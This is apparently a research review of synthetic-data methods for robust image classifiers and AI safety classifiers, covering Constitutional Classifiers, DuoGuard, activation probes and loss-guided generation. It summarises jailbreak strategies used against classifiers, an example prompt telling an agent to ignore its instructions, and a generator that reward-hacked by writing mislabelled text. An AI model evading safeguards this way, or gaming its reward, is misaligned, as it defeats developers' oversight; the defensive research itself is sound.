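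$$\tilde n \ge \frac{288\,n}{c}\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Doubling the separation $c$ therefore halves the number of examples that the theorem requires. The noise in each example stays the same while the difference between the classes grows, so each example gives a clearer indication of the right direction. The labelling classifier also makes fewer mistakes when the classes are far apart.

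This seems to contradict the analysis behind Deliberate Practice, which found examples near the boundary more informative. But that analysis assumes correct labels, while Ouyang and colleagues label their data with an imperfect classifier, which is least reliable near the boundary.

The ideal data also require moving the classes apart in exactly the direction $\mu$. A developer who knew $\mu$ would already have the classifier, so in practice the generator has to rely on an estimate of $\mu$ from an existing model.

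Separation also helped less in the simulations when there were more synthetic examples. In 100 dimensions, raising $c$ from 1 to 1.5 increased robust accuracy from 65.6% to 76.0% with 10 synthetic examples, but only from 82.4% to 83.4% with 100 examples.

To apply the idea to images, Ouyang and colleagues steer a diffusion model with a contrastive loss. A pretrained classifier turns each image into a list of features $f(x)$. In its basic form, the loss for an image $x$ with a matching image $x^+$ is

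$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k}\exp\left(f(x)^\top f(x_k)/\tau\right)}$$

where the sum runs over the other images in the batch and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The loss is low when an image's features resemble those of its match and differ from those of the rest. At each denoising step, the gradient of this loss pushes the images in a batch apart. The basic form ignores class, so it also separates two images of cats. Another version concentrates on images that have similar features but probably belong to different classes.

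Ouyang and colleagues tested Contrastive-Guided Diffusion on CIFAR-10 with the medium network and attacks of up to 8/255. They used two sampling methods, DDPM and the faster DDIM. Each figure is the average robust accuracy over three runs:

| Generated images | DDIM, unguided | DDIM, guided | DDPM, unguided | DDPM, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 56.29% | 56.60% | 56.30% | 56.18% |
| 200,000 | 57.83% | 58.24% | 58.28% | 58.62% |
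| 1 million | 59.85% | 59.99% | 59.03% | 59.74% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy was 50.42%. This is lower than in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, probably because Ouyang and colleagues had to use an unofficial version of the code, but this doesn't affect the comparisons within the table.

The first 50,000 unguided images added almost 6 points, and going to a million added another 3.56 points with DDIM and 2.73 with DDPM. Guidance changed the result by −0.12 to +0.71 points, or 0.3 on average. The standard deviation across runs was as high as 0.28 points, so some of these differences could be noise. On a traffic-sign dataset, unguided images raised robust accuracy from 46.03% to 56.01%, and guided images raised it to 56.27%.

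In the table, each doubling of the unguided data adds about 0.6 to 0.8 points, so a gain of 0.3 points from guidance is worth roughly 30% to 40% more images. Guidance saves time only if it slows generation by less than that. Entropy guidance, a different method used in Deliberate Practice, made each image take 1.82 times as long to generate. With that slowdown, a developer would do better to generate more unguided images.

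In these experiments, the quality and volume of generated data greatly improved adversarial robustness, while guidance had a small, uncertain benefit. The results don't rule out a larger benefit from loss guidance, because none of the three studies steered a generator with the robust classifier's own loss or rewarded it for improving robust accuracy. Contrastive guidance uses the features of a fixed, pretrained classifier and spreads images apart, whereas a generator rewarded for high loss would produce images that the robust classifier currently handles poorly.

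### Sketches, paintings and unfamiliar photographs

Natural distribution shift involves changes much larger than 8/255 per pixel value. Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, examined whether generated images make classifiers more robust to such changes. They used Stable Diffusion to make 1.3 million images of the ImageNet classes from 80 prompt templates, including templates for sketches and artistic renditions. The generator received no feedback from a classifier.

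They also fine-tuned a copy of Stable Diffusion on ImageNet's real photographs and generated another 1.3 million images with it. The next table shows the accuracy of the same type of classifier trained on different combinations. ObjectNet, which earlier sections have not used, contains household objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places:

| Training data | ImageNet | Sketch | R | V2 | ObjectNet |
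|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.4% | 25.0% | 42.2% | 68.5% | 40.6% |
| Original generator | 32.4% | 21.6% | 37.4% | 26.2% | 19.4% |
| Fine-tuned generator | 38.1% | 9.4% | 18.4% | 28.0% | 16.7% |
| Real plus original generator | 78.4% | 40.1% | 56.2% | 66.5% | 39.4% |
| Real plus fine-tuned generator | 78.0% | 28.2% | 41.5% | 66.0% | 37.5% |

Adding images from the original generator raised accuracy by about 15 points on sketches and 14 on renditions, without lowering accuracy on ImageNet itself. The added images slightly lowered accuracy on the two collections of photographs. Average accuracy over all five test sets rose from 51.0% to 56.1%.

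With the fine-tuned generator, the average fell to 50.2%. The classifiers trained only on generated data show that fine-tuning made the images more useful for classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it made them much less useful for sketches and renditions. Fine-tuning probably reduced the generator's range of styles. The fine-tuning data came from the original ImageNet distribution, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of fine-tuning on sketches before testing on sketches.

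The classifiers trained only on generated images also show how a measure of robustness can mislead. Bansal and Grover calculate effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet score. Averaged over several networks, effective robustness was 35.6 for training on generated images alone and 8.6 for training on real and generated images together. The classifiers trained only on generated images recognised fewer shifted images, but they scored higher mainly because their low ImageNet accuracy made their expected accuracy very low.

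### More images or different images

Bansal and Grover separated the effect of variety from that of volume in tests on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They added 130,000 generated images to an equal number of real ones and changed only the prompts:

| Prompts for the added images | Sketch | R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added images | 28.6% | 49.8% | 42.3% |
| "A photo of a" plus the class | 35.7% | 59.5% | 44.9% |
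| "A rendition of a" plus the class | 46.3% | 67.8% | 46.5% |
| 80 varied templates | 48.4% | 71.2% | 47.5% |

Plain requests for photographs account for about a third of the total gain on sketches and almost half of the gain on renditions, even though they mention neither style. Much of the rest comes from requesting images similar to the test images, which is reasonable if the developer can name the new conditions in advance.

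Robustness gains also depend on the generator's training data. Images from a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet left accuracy on sketches almost unchanged, at 27.9%. DeepAugment, which distorts real photographs by passing them through altered image-processing networks, reached 45.2% on sketches and 67.2% on renditions without a text-to-image model. Its average over the five test sets was within two points of Stable Diffusion's.

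These results make the gains from guidance under natural shift harder to interpret. Deliberate Practice outscored an unguided method by 10 points on sketches and 17 on renditions while using fewer images. More unguided data alone would probably not have closed those gaps, so guidance looks more useful here than against pixel-level attacks. But in Bansal and Grover's tests, changing the prompts raised sketch accuracy by 12.7 points with the same number of images and no classifier feedback. Part of Deliberate Practice's advantage could therefore come from differences in prompts and training between the two research groups. A fair test would compare guided images with an equal number of unguided images made from equally varied prompts.

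Feedback from the classifier is more useful when the developer cannot describe the new conditions in a prompt, because a high loss can reveal a weakness the developer did not anticipate.

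## How are safety classifiers trained on synthetic data?

Developers of safety classifiers usually generate synthetic data without feeding the classifier's loss back to the generator, though they may change the generator's instructions after seeing the classifier's errors. This approach is already a strong baseline, and loss guidance has to improve on it.

Synthetic data are attractive for training safety classifiers because real harmful requests are hard to collect. Checkervarty (2026) points out in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that labelled conversations are scarcest for the concepts developers most want to monitor. A company that wants to block questions about a new kind of weapon, for example, may have no examples. Ordinary language models can't easily fill the gap, because they often refuse to write harmful text. In *Constitutional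 Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore used a "helpful-only" model, which had no training to avoid harm. *UniGuard* (2026) describes using an uncensored model for the same reason.

Few developers rely on synthetic data alone. According to *BARRED* (2026), existing guardrails are trained on a mix of synthetic data and curated safety datasets, and training only on synthetic data suffers from too little variety and unreliable labels.

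### Why harmless lookalikes matter

When the training data has too few sensitive but harmless examples, the classifier raises false alarms, such as flagging a nurse's question about overdoses, and it can also miss more attacks.

Suppose the developer accepts false alarms on at most 1% of harmless requests, or ten in a test set of 1,000, and 50 of those 1,000 resemble harmful requests. If the classifier gives most of those 50 a probability of harm between 0.8 and 0.95, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.9 to stay within the limit. A disguised attack that scores 0.85 then gets through. If training on similar harmless requests brings their scores below 0.4, the threshold can drop to 0.5, and the classifier blocks the attack unless training has also lowered the attack's score below 0.5.

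Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without synthetic examples of specified harmless topics. Both versions were also trained on a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including these examples improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%.

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) trains a system on safe text alone. The system compares each new prompt with about 40,000 safe ones and flags it if it is unusual. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive text in one benchmark, it flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. But the safe test prompts came from the same collections as the training data, while the offensive text came from elsewhere, so the system may partly have learned to recognise the source of the text. It could also wrongly flag requests that are unusual but harmless, although the paper reports 75%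 fewer unnecessary refusals on a benchmark designed to provoke them.

### From written rules to a classifier

In January 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the paper Constitutional Classifiers. It describes classifiers meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get round a model's safeguards. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field.

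The process starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. For a classifier aimed at chemical weapons, the constitution names forbidden topics, such as producing restricted chemicals, and allowed topics. The allowed topics fall into three groups: harmless chemistry, such as school chemistry; harmless subjects outside chemistry, such as gardening advice; and harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as fake identity cards, which this classifier isn't meant to block. Leaving out any of the three groups made the classifiers worse. Some allowed topics, such as the purification of natural gas, share vocabulary with the forbidden ones.

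The helpful-only model then writes requests on all these topics, with a harmful and a harmless answer to each. Another language model removes accidental refusals. Without this step, a refusal could enter the training set labeled "harmful", which would be a label flip.

Language models then augment the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. These changes are meant to preserve the meaning, so each new version keeps the original example's label. Using more kinds of change generally made the classifiers more robust.

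The developers also add a large pool of ordinary harmless questions and answers, which Anthropic collected from contractors instead of its users' chats.

A prototype also used data from a language model that generated new attacks from descriptions of known ones. Sharma and colleagues left this source out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden topics, which made the labels noisier. They advise other developers to keep such examples away from the classification boundary. Loss guidance would deliberately produce examples near that boundary, so it would need more reliable labels than this pipeline provided.

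The finished data train two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's request, and the output classifier checks the answer as the chatbot writes it. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Its training loss is

$$\lambda \, L_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \, p(y=1 \mid x_{1:t})\big)$$

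where $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful, $x_{1:t}$ is its first $t$ tokens and $L_{\text{BCE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss for two labels. The next-token term keeps some of the model's original language training. As training proceeds, the highest probability so far gradually replaces each token's own estimate. This matches real use, where the system can't take back a decision to stop. Using the highest probability from the start could make training unstable, because only one token per answer would supply a gradient.

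### What the classifiers blocked and what they cost

Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on jailbreak techniques they had kept out of the training data. The chatbot blocked 95% of the attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

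False alarms were more common on questions close to the forbidden subject. The classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of users' chemistry questions. On chemistry questions from two academic benchmarks, the false-alarm rate was 1.5% for the easier benchmark and 26% for the harder one, GPQA. At the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions.

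The evidence from human attackers comes from the earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team it, which means trying to break it so that its developers can fix it. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten test questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. No jailbreak they submitted got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

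The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. An improved version trained for the same purpose refused about 1.74% and also blocked more of the attacks in a sample from the programme. The participants had designed those attacks against the prototype, so the comparison may overstate the improved version's advantage at blocking them.

### The second generation

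By January 2026, attackers had found ways past the separate input and output classifiers. Some spread a request through harmless text, and others had the chatbot disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the request. To counter these attacks, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request.

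The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the previous system, so the developers put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it. This first classifier screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, it is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the internal numbers the model computes while producing text. The chatbot computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

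Training the probe exposes a labelling problem. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. The label applies to the whole exchange, so an ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

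Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's raw score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and $\tau$, set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores get. A token with an average score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with −4, so the probe can score the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalises the most confident false alarms.

The next table compares the systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that answers more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers:

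| System | Computing cost, previous system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute, which fell by a factor of more than 40 relative to the exchange classifier. The refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous system to 0.05% in the final system. They contrast the final rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which gives a larger drop.

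The improvement in robustness is harder to measure. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak. At the previous system's rate, that many attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If discoveries were independent, that same rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and payments also changed between some tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

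These gains came mainly from combining classifiers more efficiently and using newer models, since the method of generating training data stayed largely the same. For future work, Cunningham and colleagues propose using data closer to real traffic, and targeted synthetic data that would teach the classifier the intended decision boundary and so reduce false alarms.

In preliminary experiments at Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues manually searched for harmless topics that a classifier blocked too often, added them to the constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced false alarms. Loss guidance would automate this search.

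### Pairs of examples from 74 generators

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a team at the technology company Ant Group, describes classifiers that protect AI agents, which can use tools and run code as well as write text. The team defined 185 kinds of risk, 160 in users' requests and 25 in agents' responses, and asked language models to write pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless, with similar wording. In one pair, a classifier can't use the word "ignore" to tell the requests apart, because the risky one tells the agent to ignore its instructions and the harmless one asks it to ignore the user's previous question because the user wants to change the subject.

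The team used 74 openly available language models as generators, on the assumption that models with different designs and training data would write different kinds of examples. The process for requests has four stages:

1. Each model receives a description of each risk and writes pairs. With 160 risks, this makes up to 11,840 prompts.
2. The models write variations on accepted risky examples. The team keeps about 1,000 examples per risk, balanced across the generators.
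3. A translation model extends the English data to 132 other languages.
4. A larger model labels every example again and discards any whose label it disputes.

A separate model also checks labels after each of the first three stages. The team removes near-duplicates within the risky set and within the harmless set, but not between them, so two almost identical requests with opposite labels can both remain. The final set contains 935,405 requests.

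Requiring models to agree on the label removes many label flips, but it can also remove good examples. If the checking model wrongly labels a harmless request as risky, the filter discards the request, even though it may be the kind of example most useful for training a classifier.

The team's ablation compared training on the first round of generated examples, the variations, or both. For the largest classifier, F1 on the team's own test of requests was 96.70% with the first round, 96.58% with the variations and 96.95% with both. On examples from other sources, the scores were 90.23%, 91.37% and 91.29%, in the same order. Combining the rounds helped little, and the combined set was about twice as large, so its size alone could explain the small gain on the team's own test. No experiment varied the number of generators or removed the pairing, so the value of each is unknown.

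In another ablation, the team tested whether the data could improve Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. They left its parameters unchanged and trained small classification layers on top. F1 rose from 67.66% to 85.23% on the team's own requests, but only from 82.28% to 85.26% on requests from other sources. Part of the larger gain probably came from learning the team's definitions of risk, which Llama Guard 3 was not built to follow.

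### From synthetic conversations to real ones

The largest *SingGuard-NSFA* classifier caught 98.6% of risky requests on the team's own test and 97.6% on the test drawn from other sources. But the published precision, recall and class sizes imply that it also flagged about 4% of harmless requests on the team's own test and 33% on the outside one, a weakness that F1 partly hides. The best competing model flagged about 73% of the harmless outside requests, so they were difficult for more than one model. These requests came from public benchmarks of attacks on agents and may look more suspicious than everyday requests.

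Two studies of linear probes and similar small classifiers better show what happens with other kinds of conversation. Both use AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect when a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences, using conversations written by GPT-4o. Particular words in their first synthetic conversations gave away the label, so they had GPT-4o invent varied situations before writing the conversations, and removed examples that a simple word-based classifier could label too easily.

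The best kind of probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data from existing collections, which were mostly natural text. But on the test data, with the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones. The best language model used for comparison caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues had also removed ambiguous conversations from the test data, so real traffic would probably be harder to classify.

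Checkervarty measured the gap more directly by comparing probes trained on synthetic conversations with probes trained on the evaluation data. Those trained on the evaluation data reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on each of three tasks: detecting high-stakes situations, detecting harmful replies, and checking whether a reply follows the user's instruction. For instruction-following, probes trained on 590 synthetic conversations written from a general description averaged only 0.71.

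The gap depends on how well the synthetic conversations cover the different kinds found in use. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds from the same collection. The existing datasets are mostly natural for high-stakes situations but include constructed examples for the other tasks:

| Task | AUROC, synthetic conversations | AUROC, existing datasets |
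|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction-following | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Probes transferred better between kinds of synthetic conversation than between kinds of conversation in the existing datasets. A developer who tests a classifier only on synthetic conversations could therefore overestimate how well it will handle unfamiliar ones.

Training a probe on one kind of high-stakes example largely prepared it for the other kinds, but for instruction-following it needed examples of each kind. Within a single kind, 7 to 11 synthetic examples typically gave half the possible improvement on all three tasks. The choice among four generators, the choice of chatbot and the detail in the prompt together explained less than 10% of the variation in how many examples a probe needed. This single-author study used far smaller classifiers than Ant Group's,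 but it suggests that covering more situations may matter more than adding more generators.

Synthetic text can differ from real use in other ways. Ilin and colleagues warn that it may lack the complexity and noise of real data, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long or multi-turn conversations.

Adding a few real examples to the synthetic data helps. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the setting in which they tested them. Training on synthetic and real data together also beat training on real conversations alone, even with 256 of them. The chatbot company could add borderline requests from its logs, but each one it uses for training leaves one fewer for testing.

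## Does feeding a safety classifier's loss back to the generator improve it?

Researchers were using classifiers to steer language models towards hard examples before chatbots came into wide use. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 274,186 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, generated with GPT-3. Toxicity classifiers of the time often flagged harmless remarks for mentioning a minority, and missed hateful ones that contained no slurs.

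For 14,174 of the statements, the researchers used a method called ALICE to make GPT-3 write text that would fool a classifier. The method builds ten versions of a sentence at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones after each new token. The score for adding token $w_{i+1}$ is

$$\lambda_L \log p_{\text{LM}}(w_{i+1} \mid w_{0:i}) + \lambda_C \log p_{\text{CLF}}(w_{0:i+1})$$

ALICE scores possible continuations using two terms, each with a weight of 0.5. The first is higher for natural wording, and the second is higher when the classifier gives more probability to the wrong label. The prompt sets the intended label, so ALICE favours continuations that the classifier classifies as harmless after hateful examples, and ones it classifies as toxic after harmless examples.

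This score has an upper limit, unlike the loss. If the classifier's probability for the right label falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the logarithm of the wrong label's probability rises by only 0.10, while the loss rises by 4.6. Once the classifier is wrong, making it more confident in the wrong label therefore adds little to the score that ALICE uses.

Fine-tuning existing classifiers on ToxiGen improved their results on three human-written datasets by 7% to 19%. However, ALICE produced only 5% of ToxiGen's statements, so most of that gain could have come from the other 95%. ALICE's classifier also stayed fixed. Later systems retrain the classifier and use its new mistakes to guide the next batch. Only one study reports separate results for a generator rewarded with the classifier's loss, and the classifier in that study got worse.

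### DuoGuard

Deng and colleagues call their system DuoGuard. Its classifier is a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters, adapted to give a probability for each of twelve kinds of harm. The generator is an uncensored language model with 8 billion parameters. They start with about 2.06 million labelled examples from public datasets, called seeds, and repeat five steps:

1. The generator receives a seed and one of two instructions, depending on the seed's label. It writes eight new requests on the same subject, in English, French, German or Spanish.
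2. The original version of the generator rates each request for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Requests written from harmless seeds must score 2 or less, and those from harmful seeds 3 or more. The filter also removes refusals and texts whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters.
3. The classifier labels the remaining requests. Those it gets wrong join the training set with the seed's label.
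4. The researchers retrain the classifier from scratch on the enlarged set.
5. They train the generator to write more requests like the ones the classifier got wrong.

The last step uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred text $x_w$ and a rejected text $x_l$, the generator's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{g(x_w)}{g_{\text{ref}}(x_w)} - \beta \log \frac{g(x_l)}{g_{\text{ref}}(x_l)}\right)$$

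where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $g$ is the generator's probability of writing the text and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference version of the generator. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. A smaller $\beta$ lets the generator move further from the reference.

In DuoGuard, the preferred text is one that the classifier gets wrong and whose harmfulness rating matches its label, so a text whose label appears to have flipped is never preferred. The rejected text is normally one that the classifier gets right. If there is none, it is one that the classifier gets wrong but whose rating doesn't match its label.

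In this procedure, the size of the classifier's loss doesn't matter. With a threshold of 0.5, a request counts the same whether the classifier gives its correct label a probability of 0.49 or 0.001. This reduces the emphasis on confident mistakes, many of which are label flips.

The filter is least reliable on the most useful requests. DuoGuard's instructions call for subtle requests that are open to interpretation, but a subtle harmful request may be rated 2 and a nurse's question about overdoses may be rated 3, and the filter would discard both. The generator also started as the same model that gives the ratings, so the two may make the same mistakes.

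### The minimax game

Deng and colleagues analyse the loop as a game. The classifier tries to lower its loss and the generator tries to raise it, subject to a KL penalty:

$$\min_{p_\phi} \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g}\left[-\log p_\phi(y \mid x)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, g_{\text{ref}})$$

For a fixed classifier, the best generator multiplies each text's original probability by $p_\phi(y \mid x)^{-1/\beta}$ and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.1 on one text and 0.9 on another. With $\beta = 1$, the first text's probability relative to the second's grows by a factor of 9. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value in the experiments, the factor is $9^{100}$, or about $10^{95}$. An ideal generator would then write almost only the texts with the highest loss. The real generator stays far from this extreme because each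 round makes only one pass over the preference pairs at a very low learning rate.

Their theorem states that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. It also states that, for a suitable $\beta$, alternating updates converge to the equilibrium, and each pair of updates shrinks the remaining error by at least a constant factor.

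The theorem concerns probability distributions, not neural networks. The objective is convex in the classifier's probabilities, so the proof can treat the prediction for each text as a separate number. In a neural network, changing one weight alters the predictions for many texts, and the loss is not convex in the weights.

The proof of convergence also needs a very large $\beta$. Its condition is

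$$\frac{4}{\alpha \, \beta \, \delta \, \gamma^{1+1/\beta}} < 1$$

where $\gamma$ is the lowest probability the classifier may give to a label, $\alpha$ is the lowest probability of any text in the generator's output, and $\delta$ is a lower bound on the rescaling constant. With $N$ possible texts, $\alpha$ is at most $1/N$, and with two labels, $\gamma$ is at most 1/2. Working through the bounds, $\beta$ has to exceed $8N$. Even with only 1,000 possible texts, it would have to exceed 8,000, and the first text in the example above would become only 0.03% more probable relative to the second. The updates might still converge at a smaller $\beta$, but the proof doesn't cover the value of 0.01.

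The theorem's assumption that every generated text has its seed's label matters more in practice. If three-quarters of the generator's instances of a particular dangerous question come from harmless seeds, the ideal classifier in this game gives that question a 0.75 probability of being "allowed". The game can therefore reach equilibrium with a classifier that lets dangerous questions through.

### DuoGuard's scores

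The table compares DuoGuard's F1 on English benchmarks with that of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3:

| Benchmark | DuoGuard, 0.5B | Llama Guard 3, 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3% | 88.4% | −6.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8% | 79.0% | −8.2 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1% | 54.0% | +16.1 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1% | 70.1% | +16.0 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7% | 48.5% | +43.2 |
| XSafety | 48.5% | 40.5% | +8.0 |
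| Average | 74.9% | 63.4% | +11.5 |

DuoGuard's average lead of 11.5 points over Llama Guard 3 is impressive for a model one-sixteenth the size, but RTP-LX accounts for more than 60% of it. DuoGuard's seed data also included the training sets of ToxicChat and BeaverTails, which probably helped it on those two tests. On the other three benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 has the higher average, 69.3% to 67.2%. One of these is XSTest, which tests for excessive caution about harmless requests, the problem that DuoGuard's synthetic data should help solve.

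In an outside test of DuoGuard, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025, *MrGuard*) compared it and several other guardrails with their own on five multilingual benchmarks. Across English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, DuoGuard's F1 was higher than Llama Guard 3's on two benchmarks and lower on three, averaging 63.3% against 66.6%. The test was harder than DuoGuard's own evaluation because DuoGuard's safety training covered only two of these languages.

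DuoGuard's data also worked for other classifiers. Deng and colleagues used it to train a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, which reached average English F1 scores of 75.7% and 76.2%. The small version of Llama Guard 3, built on the same Llama model, scored 45.2%. Synthetic examples chosen because they fooled one classifier may therefore be useful for training others. But if these runs also included the 2.06 million seeds, as DuoGuard's own training did, the seeds could account for much of the benefit.

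### What the first round changed

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training the generator. The cleanest control would be an otherwise identical run in which the generator never learns from the classifier's errors, but Deng and colleagues report no such run in the paper or its appendices.

The first synthetic batch comes from the untrained generator, so it can partly serve as a control. After that round, F1 rose substantially in French and even more in Spanish and German. Training the generator can't explain this improvement. The classifier only filtered requests, by selecting those it got wrong, and did not guide their generation.

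The first batch also changed the mix of languages. English made up 81% of the seeds but only 13% of the synthetic requests, while German made up 35%, French 27% and Spanish 24%. The mix affects performance. In a separate experiment on the seeds alone, adding French seeds to the English ones raised F1 on the French version of the OpenAI benchmark from 51.3% to 65.2%. It also raised the Spanish score by 7.4 points and the German score by 12.9, without any added Spanish or German data.

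The second batch was the first from a trained generator. Scores in the four languages moved closer together after this round, but the round also added data, so an untrained generator might have produced the same improvement. Each round took about 48 hours to generate data, 16 to train the generator and 10 to retrain the classifier, so leaving out the generator's training would save about a fifth of the time.

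### Apple's guardrail

Ilin and colleagues at Apple tested two ways of using the classifier's loss. They first trained a 300-million-parameter classifier on a cleaned combination of three public datasets: WildGuard, ToxicChat and SALAD-Bench.

In the first method, the researchers measured the classifier's loss on the training examples. They discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors, then kept the remaining examples with above-average loss. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter generator on these hard examples, used it to generate 10,000 new ones, and trained the classifier further on the new examples. The loss therefore determined which examples the generator learned to imitate, but the generator received no reward for fooling the classifier.

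In the second method, the generator did receive that reward. The researchers trained it with the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO, using the classifier's loss as the reward, before generating another 10,000 examples. They then repeated the process. The results on ToxicChat were:

| Training of the classifier | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus examples from a generator fine-tuned on hard examples | 0.572 | 0.783 |
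| Plus examples from a generator rewarded with classifier loss | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Second round of the loss reward | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The first method lowered F1 but raised AUPR, which can happen if the classifier's scores shift while its threshold stays fixed. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and the original filter blocks 70 harmful prompts and 34 harmless ones at a threshold of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.686. Further training raises the scores of both kinds of prompt, and the filter now blocks 90 harmful prompts and 125 harmless ones at the same threshold. Its F1 drops to 0.571. At a threshold of 0.8, however, it blocks 75 harmful prompts and only 25 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.75. The filter ranks prompts better than before, but the developer has to change the threshold to benefit.

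These numbers are illustrative, since Ilin and colleagues don't report precision and recall. The scores could also have shifted downwards. On the three other benchmarks, the first method raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.035, and AUPR rose or stayed the same. A shift in scores that suits most benchmarks may have put the threshold in the wrong place for ToxicChat.

It is also unclear how much the hard examples contributed, because the study doesn't compare the fine-tuned generator's output with 10,000 examples from the same generator before fine-tuning. Extra data can help even without guidance. In an earlier experiment with a weaker starting classifier, adding 100,000 ordinary synthetic examples raised AUPR on ToxicChat from 0.442 to 0.666.

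Rewarding the generator with the loss gave scores less than 0.01 below the first method's on both measures. Ilin and colleagues don't report the variation between runs, so these differences could be noise. The second round reduced F1 by another 0.096 and AUPR by 0.081. That left AUPR lower than before any new examples were added, and choosing a different threshold would not improve the ranking.

### Wrong labels and an inconsistent equation

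When Ilin and colleagues read the generated data, they found that the generator had been "reward hacking", which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. It wrote unsafe text when asked for safe text and vice versa, so the classifier's loss was high because the labels were wrong. The reward included no label check, although the researchers had used a vote among language models to check labels elsewhere in the project.

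One of their printed examples shows how difficult such a check can be. The generator produced, as a safe request, a prompt asking for a history presentation on the factors behind mass shootings in the United States. Many annotators would accept it as harmless. It could be a label flip or the kind of hard example that a filter needs.

With two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE, the generator collapsed quickly when the rewards lacked variety. Its output became repeated code comments, strings of symbols and repetitions of the word "and". GRPO avoided this by constraining updates more strongly. However, its KL penalty, as the paper defines it, compares the generator with the previous round's version, so it limits the change in each round but not the total change over several rounds.

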